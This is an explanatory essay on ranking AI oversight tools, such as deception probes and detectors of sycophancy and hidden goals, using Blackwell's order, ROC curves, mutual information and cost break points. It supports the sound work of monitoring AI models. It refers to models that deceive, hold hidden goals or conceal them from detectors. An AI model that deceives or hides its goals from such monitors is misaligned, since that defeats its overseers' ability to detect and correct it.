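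The same reasoning works for any decision with two states. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against the probability of deception. The best available payoff follows whichever line is highest, so its graph is either straight or bends upwards. The average height of such a graph at two points is never below its height at their average, so spreading out the posteriors can't reduce the expected payoff.

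QuantEcon describes a related criterion from DeGroot (1962), who compared signals by how much they reduce uncertainty. If $X$ ranks above $Y$ in the Blackwell order, then $X$ reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as $Y$ on every measure that is concave in the probabilities, including Shannon entropy. A ranking by mutual information, which is the expected fall in entropy, therefore never contradicts the Blackwell order. But it also ranks pairs of tools that the Blackwell order leaves unranked, so higher mutual information doesn't prove that a tool is better for every decision.

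### Two states: compare the ROC curves

When there are only two states, an overseer can check the order on a graph. Every rule for raising an alarm has a true positive rate and a false positive rate, which are the coordinates of a point on the ROC plot. An overseer can also reach any point on the straight line between two rules' points by randomising, for example by acting on only half of the alarms or by tossing a coin to choose between two thresholds.

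Hajek and Kang (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves*, describe the best ROC curve a signal allows. It is obtained by ranking readings by their likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely a reading is in one state as in the other, and allowing randomised rules. This curve never bends upwards. One signal ranks above another in the Blackwell order exactly when its best curve lies on or above the other's at every false positive rate.

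To see why, take the running example, where the expected loss of any alarm rule is

$$10 \times (1 - \text{true positive rate}) + 9 \times \text{false positive rate}$$

If one tool's curve is on or above the other's, that tool has at least as high a true positive rate at every false positive rate, so its lowest expected loss can't be greater. The same argument holds for other losses and priors, which change only the 10 and the 9. In the other direction, if $Y$ is a garbling of $X$, an overseer with $X$ can imitate any alarm rule based on $Y$, so the curve for $Y$ is never above the curve for $X$.

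The summary's point, at 7.5% and 60%, is on the line from the bottom left corner to Tool A's point at 10% and 80%. Beyond the summary's point, its curve falls below Tool A's, reaching only about 61% at a false positive rate of 10%. The curves of Tools A and B cross, so the tools are *incomparable*, which means each is more valuable than the other in some decision problem.

Blackwell's 1951 paper has a quicker test for two tools that only give an alarm or no alarm. One tool ranks above the other exactly when its alarm raises the probability of deception at least as high and the absence of an alarm lowers it at least as far. Tool A passes this test against its summary, because the probability after an alarm is 47% for both, and the probability after no alarm is 2.4% for Tool A and 4.6% for the summary.

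If one tool ranks above another, its AUROC is at least as high. For example, Tool A ranks above its summary, and their AUROCs are 0.85 and about 0.76. But a tool with a higher AUROC doesn't always rank above the other. Tool A doesn't rank above Tool B, whose AUROC is about 0.78.

Measured ROC curves often have dents that randomising would remove. The *AgentDecept* probe, for example, caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at the 1% false-alarm setting and 21 at the 2% setting. An overseer could use the 2% setting and ignore every alarm in a random half of the runs. That would also give false alarms on 1% of turns, but would catch 10.5 deceptive runs on average instead of 7. With only 37 runs, the dent may be due to chance. Hajek and Kang describe the standard repair, which replaces the measured curve with the lowest dent-free curve above it.

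### Two states: check every threshold

Comparing the tools at every decision threshold is another way to check the order. The table compares Tool A with its summary in this way at the 10% prior. The two losses add up to 110 in every row.

| Decision threshold | Loss from deploying a deceptive model | Loss from holding a safe model | Value of Tool A | Value of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 107.8 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
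| 5% | 104.5 | 5.5 | 2.37 | 0.40 |
| 9.1% | 100 | 10 | 6.1 | 4.325 |
| 20% | 88 | 22 | 5.06 | 3.80 |
| 40% | 66 | 44 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The six rows don't cover every threshold, but checking the thresholds equal to the posteriors, here 2.4%, 4.6% and 47%, is enough because the gap between the two tools' values changes linearly between them. Tool A's lead is 0 at 2.4%, about 2.0 at 4.6% and 0 at 47%, and it stays at 0 outside that range. Tool A is therefore at least as valuable at every threshold.

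All these decisions have two actions, but the conclusion extends to any number. Take the earlier case with the infallible manual audit, which costs 4. Deploying is best below a 4% probability of deception, auditing is best between 4% and 60%, and holding is best above 60%. For a probability $p$, the lowest expected loss is

$$\min(100p,\ 4,\ 10(1-p)) = \min(100p,\ 4) + \min(0,\ 6 - 10p)$$

The first term on the right represents the choice between deploying and auditing, which has a threshold of 4%. The second represents the amount saved by holding instead of auditing, which has a threshold of 60%. A tool's value for the three-way decision is the sum of its values for these two simpler decisions.

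Tool A is worth 1.32 here, all of it from the 4% threshold. The summary is worth nothing because the probability of deception is 4.6% even without an alarm, which is above the threshold, so the overseer audits every model. In another decision, the same summariser loses less than a third of Tool A's value.

Hu and Wu (2024) use a general version of this decomposition in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* and credit it to Li and colleagues (2022). When the state has two possible values, any decision problem with bounded payoffs is a weighted average of single-threshold problems. Hu and Wu call the payoffs in these problems V-shaped because the best expected payoff, plotted against the probability, forms two straight lines that meet at the threshold.

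Hu and Wu state the result for *proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on the probability they state and what then happens. It is proper if stating their true belief gives them the highest expected score. Every decision problem produces such a rule, in which the score is the payoff from the action that would be best if the stated probability were correct. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) credits Schervish (1989) with interpreting a proper scoring rule as a collection of yes-or-no decisions that the decision-maker might later face, with a weight for each possible threshold.

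Many overseers, such as a company buying a monitoring tool, may not know which models they will use the tool on or how serious an error would be. For such cases, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an explanation's value over a grid of scoring rules, which approximates the Blackwell order.

### Three or more states: search for the matrix

With more than two states, a single ROC curve no longer describes a signal, and checking thresholds isn't enough. The overseer can instead ask a computer to look for a garbling matrix. If $i$ stands for the state, $j$ for a reading of $X$ and $k$ for a reading of $Y$, the task is to find numbers $M_{jk}$ that satisfy

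$$M_{jk} \ge 0 \qquad \sum_k M_{jk} = 1 \text{ for every } j \qquad \sum_j P_{ij} M_{jk} = Q_{ik} \text{ for every } i, k$$

All these conditions are linear, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. Comparing a tool with 50 possible readings to one with 20, across five states, involves 1,000 unknowns and 150 equations. If the software finds a solution, $X$ ranks above $Y$. If no solution exists, the software can return weights that prove it. These weights are the payoffs of a decision problem in which $Y$ is more valuable, and the overseer can judge whether that problem resembles any real one. Repeating the search with the tools swapped checks whether $Y$ ranks above $X$.

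QuantEcon demonstrates a similar search, which minimises the squared distance between $PM$ and $Q$. One signal has three readings, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% in one state and 10%, 30% and 60% in the other. A garbling reassigns the middle reading by a coin toss, which leaves two readings with probabilities of 75% and 25%, reversed in the other state. The search found a matrix that converts the three readings into the two with almost no error. The best matrix for the opposite conversion left an error of 0.144.

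Real likelihood tables come from limited samples, so their entries are slightly wrong, and this matters more with three states than with two. An example in Blackwell's 1951 paper can be applied to a model with no hidden goal, a mild one or a serious one. The first detector raises an alarm with probability 0%, 50% or 100% in these three states. A much noisier detector with rates of 40%, 50% and 60% is a garbling of the first. If the noisier detector's middle rate is 51%, it is no longer a garbling, because any garbling of the first detector has a middle rate exactly halfway between the other two.

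The noisy detector is then better for at least one decision problem. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and the overseer can make a bet that pays 2 if the goal is mild and loses 1 otherwise. The sharp detector is worthless for this bet, because the expected payoff is 0 whether or not it raises an alarm. The noisy detector's alarm makes the bet slightly favourable, so it is worth about 0.007, which few overseers would care about. A practical search should therefore look for the matrix that brings $PM$ closest to $Q$ and report the largest remaining error. The search is still a linear programme.

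### Outputs that are ranked by construction

Some comparisons need no measurement, because one tool's output is computed from the other's. A probe's score ranks above the same score reduced to yes or no by a cutoff, since anyone who has the score can apply the cutoff. The yes-or-no answer is just as useful for one decision if the cutoff falls exactly where the posterior crosses the overseer's threshold. It may be much less useful to an overseer with a different threshold or a third option, such as an audit.

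A list of the five most active SAE features ranks above the top feature alone, because the overseer can ignore the other four. The list must be ordered by activation. Otherwise the overseer can't tell which feature was the top one, and the ranking is no longer guaranteed.

Guo and colleagues made this comparison when testing whether a model had learned from toxic comments. The value of the features to an ideal reasoner rose as the number of features went from one to three, then levelled off. The theorem rules out a fall but allows a plateau, as a simple example from Liang shows. Suppose two states are equally likely and a tool identifies the right one 75% of the time. Two independent runs agree five times out of eight, which raises the probability of the state they indicate to 90%. When they disagree, they cancel out. The overseer is still right 75% of the time, so the second run adds nothing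 if the only aim is to be right as often as possible. It would help an overseer who needs to be 80% sure before acting.

A full report ranks above its summary if the summariser saw only the report. A language model that has also read the transcript may include evidence in its summary that the report left out. The summary could then be more valuable than the report for some decisions. Guo and colleagues extend ranking by construction to explanations in general, which they treat as garblings of a model's input and output.

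Estimates from small samples can get even these rankings wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar explanations or inputs only in ways that preserve the garbling relationships, so their estimates can't rank a garbling above its source.

The Blackwell order compares each tool on its own, but most overseers already have other evidence. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a ranking still holds when the overseer adds the same further signal to both tools, if that signal is independent of both of them in each state. Without independence, the ranking can reverse. In the running example, an overseer who already has Tool A's output gains nothing from seeing it again. A separate tool with the same alarm rates as the summary, 60% and 7.5%, ranks below Tool A on its own, but if its errors were independent of Tool A's, it would be worth about 0.59 more to that overseer than a second look at Tool A's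 output.

According to Liang, a ranking of two tools holds whatever extra evidence the overseer has if the better tool's output is always enough to work out exactly what the other's would have been. A score and the same score cut at a threshold meet this condition, as do an ordered list of five features and the top feature alone. Tool A and its summary don't, because the summariser drops alarms at random.

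## Why can some tools not be ranked?

Tool A ranks above its own summary, but the Blackwell order leaves many pairs of tools unranked. Liang warns that this is the usual outcome because its requirements are so strict. Tools A and B, for example, are unranked because neither passes Blackwell's quick test against the other. An alarm from Tool A is stronger evidence of deception than one from Tool B (47% against 21%), but the absence of an alarm from Tool B is stronger evidence of safety (0.9% against 2.4%).

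The ROC curves show the same conflict. Tool A's curve is higher up to a false positive rate of about 36%, where the curves cross at a true positive rate of about 86%, and Tool B's is higher beyond that. Because the curves cross, neither tool ranks above the other under the ROC criterion for two states, which *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) credits to Blackwell and Girshick.

### How the better tool changes with the cost of a miss

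Suppose the prior is still 10% and holding a safe model still loses 10. Let $M$ be the miss cost, meaning the loss from deploying a deceptive model. The overseer can choose among four policies:

| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Deploy every model | $0.1M$ |
| Hold every model | $9$ |
| Follow Tool A | $0.02M + 0.9$ |
| Follow Tool B | $0.005M + 3.6$ |

Setting these losses equal in pairs gives the break points:

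| Equal expected losses | Miss cost | Above this miss cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1M = 0.02M + 0.9$ | 11.25 | Following Tool A is better than deploying every model |
| $0.1M = 0.005M + 3.6$ | 37.9 | Following Tool B is also better than deploying every model |
| $0.02M + 0.9 = 0.005M + 3.6$ | 180 | Following Tool B is better than following Tool A |
| $0.02M + 0.9 = 9$ | 405 | Holding every model is better than following Tool A |
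| $0.005M + 3.6 = 9$ | 1,080 | Holding every model is better than following Tool B |

Tool A is therefore better for miss costs from 11.25 to 180, and Tool B is better from 180 to 1,080. Regardless of the tools' results, the overseer deploys every model below 11.25 and holds every model above 1,080.

| Miss cost | Best action without a tool | Value of Tool A | Value of Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Deploy | 0 | 0 |
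| 50 | Deploy | 3.1 | 1.15 |
| 100 | Hold | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 180 | Hold | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 300 | Hold | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | Hold | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | Hold | 0 | 0 |

When a miss carries a loss of 1,000, following Tool A has an expected loss of 20.9. Holding every model loses only 9, so the overseer ignores Tool A, which is therefore worth 0. Following Tool B has an expected loss of 8.6, so Tool B is worth 0.4.

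The break point at 180 comes from the cases where the tools differ. In 1,000 models, Tool B holds back 270 extra safe ones, for a total loss of 2,700. Its 15 extra catches make up for that loss if each avoids a loss of at least 180.

The outer break points are the miss costs at which the decision threshold equals one of the posteriors. At a miss cost of 11.25, the threshold is 10/21.25, or 47%, which is the probability of deception after an alarm from Tool A. At 1,080, it is 0.9%, the probability of deception when Tool B raises no alarm. Below 11.25 or above 1,080, neither tool can move the probability across the threshold.

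All five break points depend on the prior. If 1% of models are deceptive, Tool B overtakes Tool A at a miss cost of 1,980 instead of 180. If 20% are deceptive, it does so at 80. Two teams with different priors could therefore be right to choose different tools, even if they agree on how bad a miss is and trust the same likelihood tables.

Some incomparable pairs of tools are closer to a ranking than others. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) mentions the Le Cam deficiency, which is the smallest error left after garbling one signal to imitate another. Tool A's signal can be garbled to match Tool B's alarm rates to within 6.8 percentage points in both states, but Tool B's can match Tool A's only to within 16.7 points. Tool A is therefore closer to being an adequate replacement for Tool B than the reverse, although this doesn't help an overseer whose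 miss cost is 1,000.

### Tools that detect different flaws

With two states, tools can only disagree about how to trade misses against false alarms. A third state allows them to differ in what they detect. Suppose 80% of models are normal, 10% are sycophantic and 10% have a hidden goal. Two hypothetical detectors have equally good error rates, each for its own flaw:

| | Normal | Sycophantic | Hidden goal |
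|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the sycophancy detector | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Alarm from the goal detector | 10% | 10% | 90% |

The overseer has to decide whether to retrain a model to remove sycophancy. Retraining a model that doesn't need it loses 10, and leaving a sycophantic model as it is loses 40, so retraining is the better choice only if the probability of sycophancy is above 20%. Without a tool, the overseer leaves the model alone, for an expected loss of 4. The sycophancy detector reduces this to 1.3, so it is worth 2.7. The goal detector is worth nothing, because the probability of sycophancy is 5.6% after its alarm and 11% otherwise, so the overseer leaves the model alone either way.

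The values are reversed if the overseer must decide whether to open an investigation into a hidden goal, with the same two losses:

| Decision | Sycophancy detector | Goal detector |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain against sycophancy, or not | 2.7 | 0 |
| Investigate a hidden goal, or not | 0 | 2.7 |
| Hold the model if it has either flaw, or deploy it | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The sycophancy detector would still have a value of 0 in the second row even if it were infallible. If it raised no alarm, the model would certainly not be sycophantic, but the probability of a hidden goal would rise only to 11%. In a problem with two states, by contrast, an infallible tool ranks above every other tool.

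*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) explains this kind of failure in general terms. Some decision may depend entirely on telling two particular states apart, and a tool that separates those two less well than its rival can't rank above it, however well it separates the others. Liang sets an exercise in which the prior, the actions and the signals stay fixed. Changing only which of two actions is right in the third state reverses which signal is more valuable.

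Adding states to a decision problem can make two ranked tools incomparable. For example, one detector may rank above another when an overseer groups all flaws together as "unsafe", but neither may rank above the other once the overseer asks which flaw the model has.

### What the AUROC leaves out

An obvious way to avoid incomparability is to give every tool a score, since any two numbers can be put in order. Several common scores favour Tool A:

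| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| Mutual information at a 10% prior | 0.163 bits | 0.092 bits |
| Reduction in expected squared error at a 10% prior | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Value at a miss cost of 100 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Value at a miss cost of 300 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

For a tool that only gives an alarm or no alarm, the AUROC is the average of the share of deceptive models it catches and the share of safe models it passes. This gives equal weight to missing every deceptive model and holding back every safe one. At a 10% prior, the two are equally bad when the miss cost is 90, because 0.1 × 90 = 0.9 × 10. The AUROC therefore ranks alarm-only tools correctly for an overseer who, without a tool, would be indifferent between deploying and holding. For miss costs between 180 and 1,080, it puts Tools A and B in the wrong order.

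For tools with more than two readings, the AUROC doesn't match the value of information in any decision. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) calls a measure of information *valid* if it equals the value of information in some decision problem. A score for a whole signal is valid exactly when it equals the expected reduction in some concave measure of uncertainty. Under a valid score, a tool that reveals the truth half the time, at random, and otherwise shows nothing must therefore score halfway between a perfect tool and no tool.

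The AUROC fails this test. It is 0.5 with no tool and 1 with a perfect one, so the half-time tool should score 0.75, but it scores 0.875. The AUROC is the probability that a random deceptive model gets a higher reading than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. The half-time tool produces a tie only when it shows nothing for both models, which happens for a quarter of the pairs. It orders the other three quarters correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875.

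*Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) describes a related objection from the statistician David Hand. The AUROC can be read as an average over possible cutoffs, but the weights in that average depend on the classifier, so two classifiers with different score distributions are judged on different mixtures of decisions. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes in advance a distribution over the relative severity of false positives and false negatives. Defenders of the AUROC replied that Hand's distribution was an unnatural guess, and that the AUROC is consistent under slightly different assumptions. Choosing between Tools A and B with either score requires an assumption about how much each kind of error matters, and an overseer is better placed to make that assumption than the inventor of a score.

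Switching to a score at a fixed cutoff creates other problems. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images at the default cutoff of 0.5. On the hardest images, the detector LASTED had an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the generated images, because it gave almost every image a score below the cutoff. EFFORT came second on the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, even though it flagged 59% of real images as generated. The correlation between the detectors' ranks by F1 and by AUROC was 0.35.

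LASTED's low detection rate may be due more to the cutoff than to the signal. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that two classifiers can have identical ROC curves and still differ in accuracy and F1. An overseer who can move the cutoff should value two such classifiers equally.

Researchers who build probes often report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that this can matter more than the AUROC in high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly. The measure is sensible for an overseer who can tolerate very few false alarms. But it favours Tool A, which can catch 8% of deceptive models at that rate if the overseer acts on a random tenth of its alarms, compared with about 2% for Tool B. An overseer with a miss cost of 300 should accept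 far more false alarms, and would choose the wrong tool by this measure.

### The one decision that mutual information fits

Mutual information is better justified than the AUROC as a measure of a tool's value, because a signal's mutual information with the state is exactly its value in one decision problem, which Frankel and Kamenica describe. In this problem, the decision-maker reports a probability for each state and receives the logarithm of the probability given to the true state. A probability of 50% scores about −0.69, 1% scores about −4.6, and 0% scores minus infinity.

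Few overseers face a decision problem in which Shannon entropy measures the loss from not knowing the state. Frankel and Kamenica note that no problem with finite payoffs has this property, and no deployment decision has an infinite loss.

They also show that, with two states, mutual information is a weighted sum of a signal's values across all decision thresholds. The weight on a threshold $r$ is $1/(r(1-r))$, which is about 101 at a threshold of 1% and only 4 at 50%. If every threshold gets the same weight, the sum is instead the reduction in expected squared error. Tool A scores almost three times as high as Tool B by that measure, but only 1.8 times as high by mutual information, which puts more weight on very low thresholds, where Tool B does well.

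The overseer in the running example has a single threshold, so a sum over all thresholds can give the wrong answer. Reductions in squared error have the same limitation. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) notes that two sets of probability judgments can have equal resolution, a standard measure of how well judgments separate the outcomes, and still support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

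Other natural measures don't match any decision. An overseer might judge a finding by how far it moves the probability of deception, so that Tool A's alarm would count for 37 percentage points. Frankel and Kamenica prove that no such distance between prior and posterior can be valid. A valid measure of single findings must be zero when a finding leaves the probabilities unchanged, must never be negative, and must give the same expected total for two signals in whichever order they arrive. Distances fail the last condition. Squared distance satisfies it, and so does Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose average over findings is mutual information.

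### Less information but more value

Tool A carries more mutual information than Tool B at every prior, not just at 10%, but Tool B is worth more at a miss cost of 300. So even if one tool carries more mutual information at every prior, that doesn't establish a Blackwell ranking. Rauh and colleagues credit this result to Körner and Marton (1975).

The two rankings can differ widely. Suppose one tool always gives a verdict and is wrong 10% of the time, while a second is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. Results collected in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information for Linear Codes* (2024) imply that the second tool ranks above the first in the Blackwell order only if it abstains at most 20% of the time, but that it carries at least as much mutual information at every prior until it abstains about 47% of the time. The 47% limit also follows from the formula in *A Quantitative Version of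 More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024).

Suppose one tool always answers and is right 90% of the time, while another abstains 40% of the time but is always right when it answers. If both states are equally likely and both errors equally bad, the first tool is better, even though it has less mutual information with the state. An overseer who uses the second tool and guesses whenever it abstains is right only 80% of the time. When a miss is extremely harmful, the second tool is better, because the overseer can hold the model back whenever the tool abstains.

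Rauh and colleagues give a stranger example, in which blurring the distinction between two states makes a tool more valuable. Their states are abstract, but the example can be applied to an auditor trying to explain a model's odd behaviour. The cause is either a harmless quirk, sycophancy or a hidden goal. The auditor has time to investigate sycophancy or a hidden goal, but not both, and gets a payoff of 1 for investigating the true cause. If the cause is the quirk, the payoff is 0 either way.

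| | Quirk | Sycophancy | Hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Low reading from the original tool | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Low reading from the blurred tool | 67% | 67% | 0% |

The blurred tool responds the same way to the quirk and to sycophancy. For each, its chance of a low reading is the average of the original tool's chances for the two. With the original tool, the quirk is 75% likely and sycophancy 25% likely after a low reading, so the auditor investigates sycophancy. After a high reading, sycophancy and a hidden goal are equally likely. The auditor's expected payoff is 3/8, no better than investigating sycophancy every time without a tool.

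With the blurred tool, sycophancy is 50% likely after a low reading and a hidden goal is 50% likely after a high one. The auditor investigates whichever is more likely, which raises the expected payoff to 1/2. The original tool carries 0.66 bits of mutual information, more than twice the blurred tool's 0.31, but much of that information helps identify the quirk, which doesn't affect the payoff.

This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem because the blurred tool isn't a garbling of the original. Blurring changes how the tool responds to the states, and can improve its response to a state that matters. Here it raises the chance of a low reading under sycophancy from 33% to 67%.

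Rauh and colleagues also state that the blurred signal carries less mutual information at every prior, but for these two likelihood tables that is true only at some priors, including the one in the example. If the auditor rules out the quirk and considers the other two causes equally likely, the blurred tool carries 0.46 bits and the original 0.19. The more general claim is that a signal can carry less mutual information at every prior and still be more valuable. That claim doesn't depend on this example, since Tools A and B and the tool that abstains all support it.

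### Real crossings and chance ones

Researchers estimate ROC curves from samples, and sampling error can hide a real crossing. Suppose researchers test Tools A and B on 20 deceptive models, and on enough safe ones to measure the false positive rates accurately. On average, Tool A will miss four of the 20 and Tool B will miss one. But Tool B has about a 7.5% chance of missing three or more. If it does, and Tool A misses four, Tool A will rank above Tool B for every decision in the estimated tables.

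Sampling error can also make two curves appear to cross when the true curves don't, and a larger sample doesn't always prevent this. For example, a separate tool might have the same alarm rates as Tool A's summary, 60% and 7.5%. Tool A ranks above it, but an alarm from either tool raises the probability of deception to 47%, so their true curves coincide up to a false positive rate of 7.5%. In a sample of any size, random error will put one curve slightly above the other in that range, and about half the time Tool A's will be the lower one.

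*Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (Hsu and Lieli, 2021) provides a test of the hypothesis that one tool's ROC curve is on or above another's everywhere. At each false positive rate, the researcher calculates how far the supposedly lower curve rises above the other, divides that by its standard error, and keeps the largest result. To see how large that result could be by chance, the researcher gives the cases random weights, recalculates both curves, and records how much the gap between them changes. Repeating this many times gives a critical value.

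An overseer should run the test in both directions. If the data reject both hypotheses, the crossing is probably real and the tools are incomparable. If only one is rejected, the data are compatible with a ranking but don't prove it. If neither is rejected, the curves may be nearly identical or the sample may be too small to tell.

Two of the test's conditions matter for probes. Standard methods can be badly misleading when researchers use the same data to train a classifier and to draw its curve. Researchers can solve this by testing on separate data, which leaves a smaller sample, or by using Hsu and Lieli's correction. Their method assumes that the cases are independent. Turns from the same transcript usually aren't, so researchers should treat each transcript as one case.

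Tools that output probabilities can also be compared by their average losses at every decision threshold. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) calls the resulting plot a Murphy diagram and notes that if two curves cross, neither forecaster dominates. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) adds confidence intervals to a comparison of official and automated thunderstorm forecasts. The official forecasts were significantly better at a threshold of 9.5%, but not at 29.5%. This helps someone who knows their threshold, but looking for a crossing anywhere on the plot involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance.

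In *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization* (2017), Ehm and Krüger avoid this by testing all thresholds together. They calculate the difference between the two forecasts' losses for each case at every threshold, add up the differences across cases, and find the threshold where the supposedly better forecast does worst. They then flip the sign of each case's differences at random, many times, to see how large that shortfall could be by chance. The method needs few assumptions about how the data arose, but its validity as a one-sided test depends on an inequality that they state as a conjecture.

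A plot without such a test can only suggest a ranking. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether white blood cells were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's predictions. Once corrected for miscalibration, the later judgments were more spread out by Blackwell's criterion at every point on the plot, but only slightly. The paper describes this check as descriptive rather than inferential, so a gap that small could be due to chance.

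## Can narrower assumptions rank more tools?

Blackwell's order leaves Tools A and B unranked because it covers every decision problem, including many that no overseer will face. Weaker orders rank more pairs, but they require assumptions about the decision, the overseer or the amount of data.

### Bounding the costs

At a 10% prior, Tool A is worth at least as much as Tool B if the loss from a miss is no more than 180, which is 18 times the loss from holding a safe model. An overseer who is sure the ratio of these losses is below 18 can choose Tool A without estimating it exactly.

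The limit of 18 depends on the prior. Let $p$ be the prior, $M$ the miss cost and $F$ the loss from holding a safe model. Tool A misses 15 percentage points more of the deceptive models, and Tool B holds 30 points more of the safe ones. Following Tool A is therefore better when $0.15pM < 0.3(1-p)F$, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{M}{F} < 2$$

If the prior could be as high as 15%, the cost ratio has to be below about 11.3 to guarantee that Tool A is at least as good.

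When the overseer has more than two actions, the bound has to hold for each decision threshold separately. With the miss cost back at 100 and the infallible manual audit available at a cost of 4, the overseer chooses between deploying and auditing. Auditing a safe model wastes 4, and deploying a deceptive one loses 96 more than auditing it. The relevant ratio is therefore 24, which is above 18, even though the ratio of 100 to 10 is below it. Tool B is worth 1.68 in this decision and Tool A is worth 1.32.

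Medical researchers use the same idea in decision curves, which plot a test's value over a limited range of thresholds.

### A worst case that is always zero

Guo and colleagues suggest a single number for an evaluator who is unsure of the payoffs. Their "robust" value is a signal's lowest value at any decision threshold from 0 to 1.

This number is zero for every tool, even a perfect one. At a threshold of 0, holding a safe model causes no loss, so an overseer without a tool can hold every model and lose nothing. At a threshold of 1, deploying a deceptive model causes no loss, so the overseer can deploy every model. Excluding the two endpoints doesn't help, because a perfect tool's value approaches zero near them, and Tool A's value is exactly zero at every threshold below 2.4% or above 47%.

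A worst case is informative only over a bounded range, and even then it depends on the unit. Suppose the miss cost is somewhere between 50 and 300. Each tool's lowest value is at one end of that range:

| Miss cost | Value of Tool A | Value of Tool B | Tool A, divided by miss cost | Tool B, divided by miss cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.1 | 1.15 | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| 300 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.007 | 0.013 |

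In the original units, Tool A has the better worst case (2.1 against 1.15). Guo and colleagues' formula divides the payoffs at each threshold by the loss from a miss, so that loss is always 1. Tool B then has the better worst case (0.013 against 0.007). An overseer who knows the loss from holding a safe model, but not the harm from a deceptive one, should probably keep the original units. With either scaling, the tool with the better worst case is still the worse choice at one end of the range.

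### Graded responses

Many overseers choose from a scale of responses, such as ignoring a model's behaviour, reviewing it or suspending the model. The states may also form a scale, such as no hidden goal, a mild one or a serious one. A decision problem is *monotone* if a stronger response that is worthwhile in one state is also worthwhile in every worse state. In 1988, the statistician Erich Lehmann proposed an order that compares signals only on monotone problems.

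In *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, Cheng and Kim (2026) define Lehmann's order through a looser kind of garbling than Blackwell's. Blackwell's garbling must add the same noise in every state. Lehmann's order also allows noise that depends on the state, as long as it makes high readings more likely in the milder states, which can only weaken the link between high readings and bad states.

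Here are two hypothetical detectors that Lehmann's order ranks and Blackwell's doesn't:

| | No hidden goal | Mild goal | Serious goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the sharp detector | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Alarm from the blunt detector | 20% | 48% | 80% |

The blunt detector isn't a garbling of the sharp one, because its middle alarm rate is 48% and a garbling would need 50%, halfway between its outer two rates. But someone who knew the state could reproduce the blunt detector from the sharp one by dropping one alarm in nine and turning some silences into alarms: about 12% of them if there is no hidden goal, 7% if it is mild and none if it is serious. These extra alarms are more common in milder states, so the sharp detector ranks higher in Lehmann's order.

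To see the difference this makes, suppose the three states have prior probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the losses are as follows:

| | No hidden goal | Mild goal | Serious goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Review | 4 | 4 | 40 |
| Suspend | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Without a tool, the overseer reviews every model, for an expected loss of 7.6. With either detector, the overseer suspends models that trigger an alarm and ignores the rest. The sharp detector reduces the loss to 4.1 and the blunt one to 6.72, so they are worth 3.5 and 0.88. The blunt detector can be worth more than the sharp one only in a decision that isn't monotone, such as the earlier bet that the goal is mild.

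Cheng and Kim note that Lehmann's order is the same as Blackwell's when there are only two states, so it doesn't rank Tools A and B. Lehmann's order also requires states with a natural order, which sycophancy and a hidden goal don't have. And a higher reading must always shift the odds towards worse states. But a model with a serious hidden goal might conceal it better than a model with a mild one and set off fewer alarms, and then the order doesn't apply.

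Another drawback is that an overseer can't add noise that depends on the state, because the state is what the overseer is trying to find out. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (Yang and Yang, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. Blackwell's order can be described either by the value of signals or by the information they add. For people who update by Bayes' rule, no order that ranks more pairs than Blackwell's can be described in both ways.

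### Balanced decisions

Weber (2009), in *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments*, proposes an order for tools that only give an alarm or no alarm. It compares two likelihood ratios, one for each reading:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, as evidence of deception | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 0.95 / 0.4 = 2.375 |
| No alarm, as evidence of safety | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 0.6 / 0.05 = 12 |

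One tool ranks above another if both its ratios are at least as high as the other's. Weber recommends this order for "balanced" decisions, in which the expected gains from acting correctly in the two states are similar enough. In the running example these gains are 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the decision is well balanced for both tools. But each tool has one higher ratio, so this order can't rank them.

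This order is no weaker than Blackwell's, because comparing the two ratios is the same as Blackwell's quick test for alarm-only tools. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) gives the condition correctly, citing a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick. Weber believed Blackwell's order required a tool to catch at least as many bad cases and flag no more good ones, but that condition is too strict and comes from a proof that multiplies two matrices in the wrong order.

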